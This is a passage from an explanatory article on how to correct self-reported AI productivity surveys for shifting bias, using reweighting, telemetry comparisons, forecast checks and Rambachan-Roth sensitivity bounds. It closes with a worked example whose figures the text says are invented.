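The overall average rises by 0.4. Comparing only the people who answered in both years reduces the rise to 0.33, but that comparison still gives too much weight to the enthusiasts, whose reports rose more. To restore the original mix, the analyst counts each remaining enthusiast 1.25 times (100 ÷ 80) and each remaining skeptic 2.5 times (100 ÷ 40). The second-year average is then 1.7x, a rise of 0.3.

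Following individuals helps because the survey has everyone's first answers, including those of people who later left, so the analyst can weight by initial opinion as well as by job or age. Job can matter too, because a change in the share of leaders among respondents could move the average. In Atlassian's 2026 survey, according to InfoQ, engineering leaders reported spending more time managing and correcting AI output than developers did.

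Reweighting assumes that the skeptics who left would have changed their answers as much as the skeptics who stayed. If they left because AI had disappointed them, the corrected trend is still too high. Reweighting also doesn't make the original group representative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part in its survey, and following them for years would show their trend, which might differ from everyone else's.

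### Compare measures with different biases

If two measures with unrelated errors show the same trend, a change in bias is a less likely explanation, because both biases would have had to move in the same direction by coincidence. For office work, the obvious measure to compare with self-reports is *telemetry*, the automatic record of what people do on their computers.

*Mind the Gap* (Beller, Orgovan and colleagues, 2020) compared computer activity with self-rated productivity for 81 software developers at Microsoft, who submitted 1,479 daily ratings of one to five stars over five weeks. Time spent coding explained 7% of the variation in the ratings, and time in other applications added only 2 percentage points. Allowing each developer a personal baseline raised the total to 34%. Some people evidently give higher ratings than others, which is another reason to follow the same individuals.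 Adding facts about the day, such as bad sleep or interruptions, brought the total to 47%.

Daily ratings and telemetry measure largely different things. When they disagree, one may have drifted, or both may be accurately measuring different aspects of the work.

Agreement between a self-report and another measure is weak evidence if the two share a cause. Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with AI*, analyzed two years of logs from 800 developers, half of whom used an AI assistant, and separately surveyed 62 AI users. In the logs, the AI users wrote much more code, but also deleted much more and switched contexts more often. The people surveyed reported higher productivity and little other change. The logs and the survey both suggest higher output, but developers may feel productive because they see more code. An assistant that wrote needlessly long code would then raise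 both measures without making the work more valuable.

Using telemetry also requires assuming that bias is constant. Anthropic reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) assumes that a line of code is as good and as concise as before, and concludes from this increase that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output. Others at METR disagree. If code had become twice as wordy, the eightfold increase would amount to only a fourfold increase in content. The results also depend on the choice of data. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026) cites studies with direct records of AI use in which the increase in merged changes ranged from a few percent to over 60%.

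A log-based estimate can also be higher than people's own estimates. METR (2026) used an AI judge to estimate, from 5,305 transcripts of seven staff members' work with Claude Code, how long an experienced engineer would have needed without AI. Compared with the time the staff had spent, these estimates implied that they worked about 1.5 to 13 times as fast, depending on the person. Several of them also estimated their own speedup on a few days, and each estimate was lower than the one from the transcripts. METR treats the transcript figures as a loose upper limit, partly because the judge tended to overestimate how long tasks would take without AI.

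An analyst can run the same AI judge, with the same instructions, on transcripts from two dates, so its standards don't rise as a person's might. But the work it judges can still change, for example if staff give AI more low-value tasks each year.

Two questions on the same form are less independent than a question and a log, because one mood can affect both answers. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He et al., 2026) surveyed 2,989 developers at the bank BNY Mellon. Of these, 86% were satisfied with their AI assistant, but around 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week. The correlation between the two answers was only 0.34, so satisfaction is a poor substitute for a question about time. Growing enthusiasm could plausibly still raise both answers.

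Asking about money has a similar weakness. METR's median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but the offer was hypothetical, so respondents could exaggerate without losing any money. METR suggests making the question real by taking away some people's access for a month.

Agreement between two measures is most convincing when their biases are expected to have moved in opposite directions. Suppose publicity makes staff exaggerate the uplift from AI more each year, while a trial increasingly underestimates it because developers withhold the tasks where AI helps most. If the self-reports and the trial both still show a rise, the true uplift almost certainly rose, by an amount between the two estimates.

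### Compare earlier forecasts with later reports

METR wants to survey the same technical workers again and compare their forecasts for March 2027, which had a median of 2.5x, with what they report when that date arrives. If they report 1.8x, either AI improved less than they expected or their standards rose. A then-test, in which they also rate 2026 again, would help separate these explanations, although people can misremember.

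A forecast that matches the later report offers limited reassurance, because people may report what they expected to find. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers' forecasts of how much time AI would save them were close to their estimates afterwards, but AI didn't save them time.

Forecasts that anyone can check are more useful. A company could ask its engineers every spring how many planned features they will finish by summer, then count how many they finish. If they finish 80% of what they forecast one year and 50% the next, they may have become more optimistic, and their estimates of AI's benefits could have drifted too. A steady 80% would suggest that their general optimism hasn't changed, but they could still have become more optimistic about AI.

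### Work out how much drift would overturn the trend

An analyst with no second source can at least calculate how large the drift would have to be to reverse the conclusion. If people multiply their true uplift by an inflation factor, then

growth in reports = growth in true uplift × growth in inflation factor

The self-reported uplift in METR's data rose from 1.3x to 2x, a factor of 1.54. The true uplift therefore rose too, unless the factor by which respondents inflate it grew at least as much, for example from 1.3 to 2. A smaller increase in inflation would be enough to make a stronger claim false, such as that the true uplift rose by at least 20%.

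| Claim about the true uplift | Fails if the inflation factor grew by more than |
|---|---|
| It rose | 1.54 |
| It rose by at least 20% | 1.28 |
| It rose by at least 40% | 1.10 |

The threshold is a different number on another scale. If an analyst assumes that people exaggerate their *gain*, which rose from 0.3 to 1.0 in the reports, that exaggeration would have to become 3.3 times as large to produce the whole rise. Both numbers describe the same situation, so the analyst should compare a threshold only with drift measured on the same scale. Because of sampling error, the data may also be consistent with reports having grown by a factor of only 1.3, in which case 1.3 is the safer threshold.

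### Limit future drift by past drift

A threshold is easier to judge with a record of how much the bias has moved before. Rambachan and Roth (2022), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, build a method on this idea for difference-in-differences studies. A policy can have no effect before it starts (as long as nobody acts in anticipation of it), so any difference between the two groups' trends in those years is bias. Their method assumes that

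largest later drift ≤ M̄ × largest earlier drift

where both drifts are changes from one period to the next. Setting M̄ to 0 means assuming exactly parallel trends. With M̄ = 1, the bias can change by as much as it ever did in the earlier data, which Rambachan and Roth consider a natural benchmark when there are about as many periods before the policy as after it.

The guide to *HonestDiD*, their software for the method, applies it to the American states that expanded Medicaid in 2014. With M̄ = 1, the expansion raised the share of low-income childless adults with insurance that year by between 1.7 and 7.2 percentage points. With M̄ = 1.5 the range is 0.9 to 8.0 points, and with M̄ = 2 the range just includes zero. The *breakdown value*, the largest M̄ at which the conclusion that coverage rose still holds, is therefore about 2.

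Survey responses alone don't show the bias, so the company must have measured some earlier drift itself. Suppose it validated its survey three years in a row and found that staff overstated their uplift by 0.20, 0.30 and 0.25. The largest yearly drift was 0.10. In the fourth year it skips the validation, and reported uplift rises by 0.40. With M̄ = 1, drift that year is at most 0.10, so the true rise is between 0.30 and 0.50. The breakdown value is 4, because drift would have to be four times the largest measured drift to account for the whole rise. If the company had skipped validation for two years and reported uplift had risen by 0.40 in total, drift could have accumulated over both years, and the breakdown value would be 2.

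A bias that has been growing steadily needs a different limit. If the overstatements had been 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, the obvious guess for the fourth year would be 0.50. The reported rise of 0.40 would then be 0.10 drift and 0.30 real change. Rambachan and Roth let the analyst limit how far the bias can depart from such a line. Allowing a departure of up to 0.05 either way gives a true rise between 0.25 and 0.35. They also allow restrictions on the direction in which the bias changes, so an analyst who is confident that publicity has only increased exaggeration can rule out a true rise larger than the reported one.

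The earlier drifts are also estimates, and they can be inaccurate when the validation samples are small. Roth and colleagues point out that the method's ranges tend to get wider when the earlier data are noisier, whereas an ordinary test for drift becomes easier to pass. Because the method uses the largest past drift, one unusual year can determine the result. *Beyond Pretrends* (2026) generalizes the method so that an analyst can use the average of past drifts instead. In the first example above, the average size of the drift was 0.075, which would narrow the range slightly.

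*A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) raises a further problem. If people change their behavior because they expect a policy, the differences between groups before it takes effect are a mixture of bias and real effects. A control question can have a similar problem. If the code search tool improved one year without the analyst knowing, the analyst would mistake the improvement for drift and set the limit too high.

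No calculation can show which M̄ is right. Past drift is a poor guide when something new happens between surveys, such as a bonus for using AI or the release of a heavily publicized model.

### The checks applied to one survey

Suppose a software company asks its engineers every March how many times as much work they get done with AI as without it. It announces that this uplift rose from 1.40x in 2025 to 2.00x in 2026. The company also has the following figures, which are invented for this example.

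| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Uplift as announced | 1.40x | 2.00x |
| Uplift, original wording only | 1.40x | 1.85x |
| Uplift, original wording and 2025 mix of respondents | 1.40x | 1.75x |
| Benefit of the unchanged code search tool | 1.20x | 1.25x |
| Merged changes per engineer | 10 a week | 14 a week |
| Features finished, as a share of forecast | 80% | 78% |
| Overstatement among 50 engineers whose work it timed | 0.25 | Not measured |

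From the timed sample, we estimate that the true uplift in 2025 was about 1.15x. The company timed nobody in 2026, so we can't use the sample to check whether the overstatement has changed. The answers about code search rose by 0.05, so respondents may have become slightly more generous in general.

The wording makes a larger difference. In 2026, half of the engineers were asked a new question about how much *faster* they worked, and their answers averaged 2.15x. The other half were asked the original question and averaged 1.85x. The announced 2.00x is the average of the two, so the new wording accounts for a quarter of the announced rise of 0.60. Skeptics had also dropped out more often than enthusiasts, and reweighting for this lowers the 1.85x to 1.75x. The comparable rise is therefore 0.35.

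Merged changes rose by 40%, but this adds little evidence because the company shows engineers their own counts on a dashboard, and the engineers may have based their answers on those counts. The feature forecasts were about as optimistic in both years, which is weak evidence that the bias stayed constant.

If the true uplift had not risen, the overstatement would have to have grown from 0.25 to at least 0.60. The company has asked about code search every year since 2022, and the average answer never changed by more than 0.08 from one year to the next. If the overstatement changed by no more than that (M̄ = 1), the true rise is between 0.27 and 0.43. The breakdown value is about 4.4, or about 3 if sampling error could account for 0.10 of the rise.

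The company can reasonably say that uplift rose, though probably by much less than it announced. The main remaining doubt is about enthusiasm specific to AI, which the code search question can't detect. Timing another 50 engineers in 2026 and asking them the original question would address this. If those engineers also overstated their uplift by 0.25, the estimated drift would be zero, plus or minus 0.16, and the true rise would be between 0.19 and 0.51, before allowing for sampling error in the main survey.
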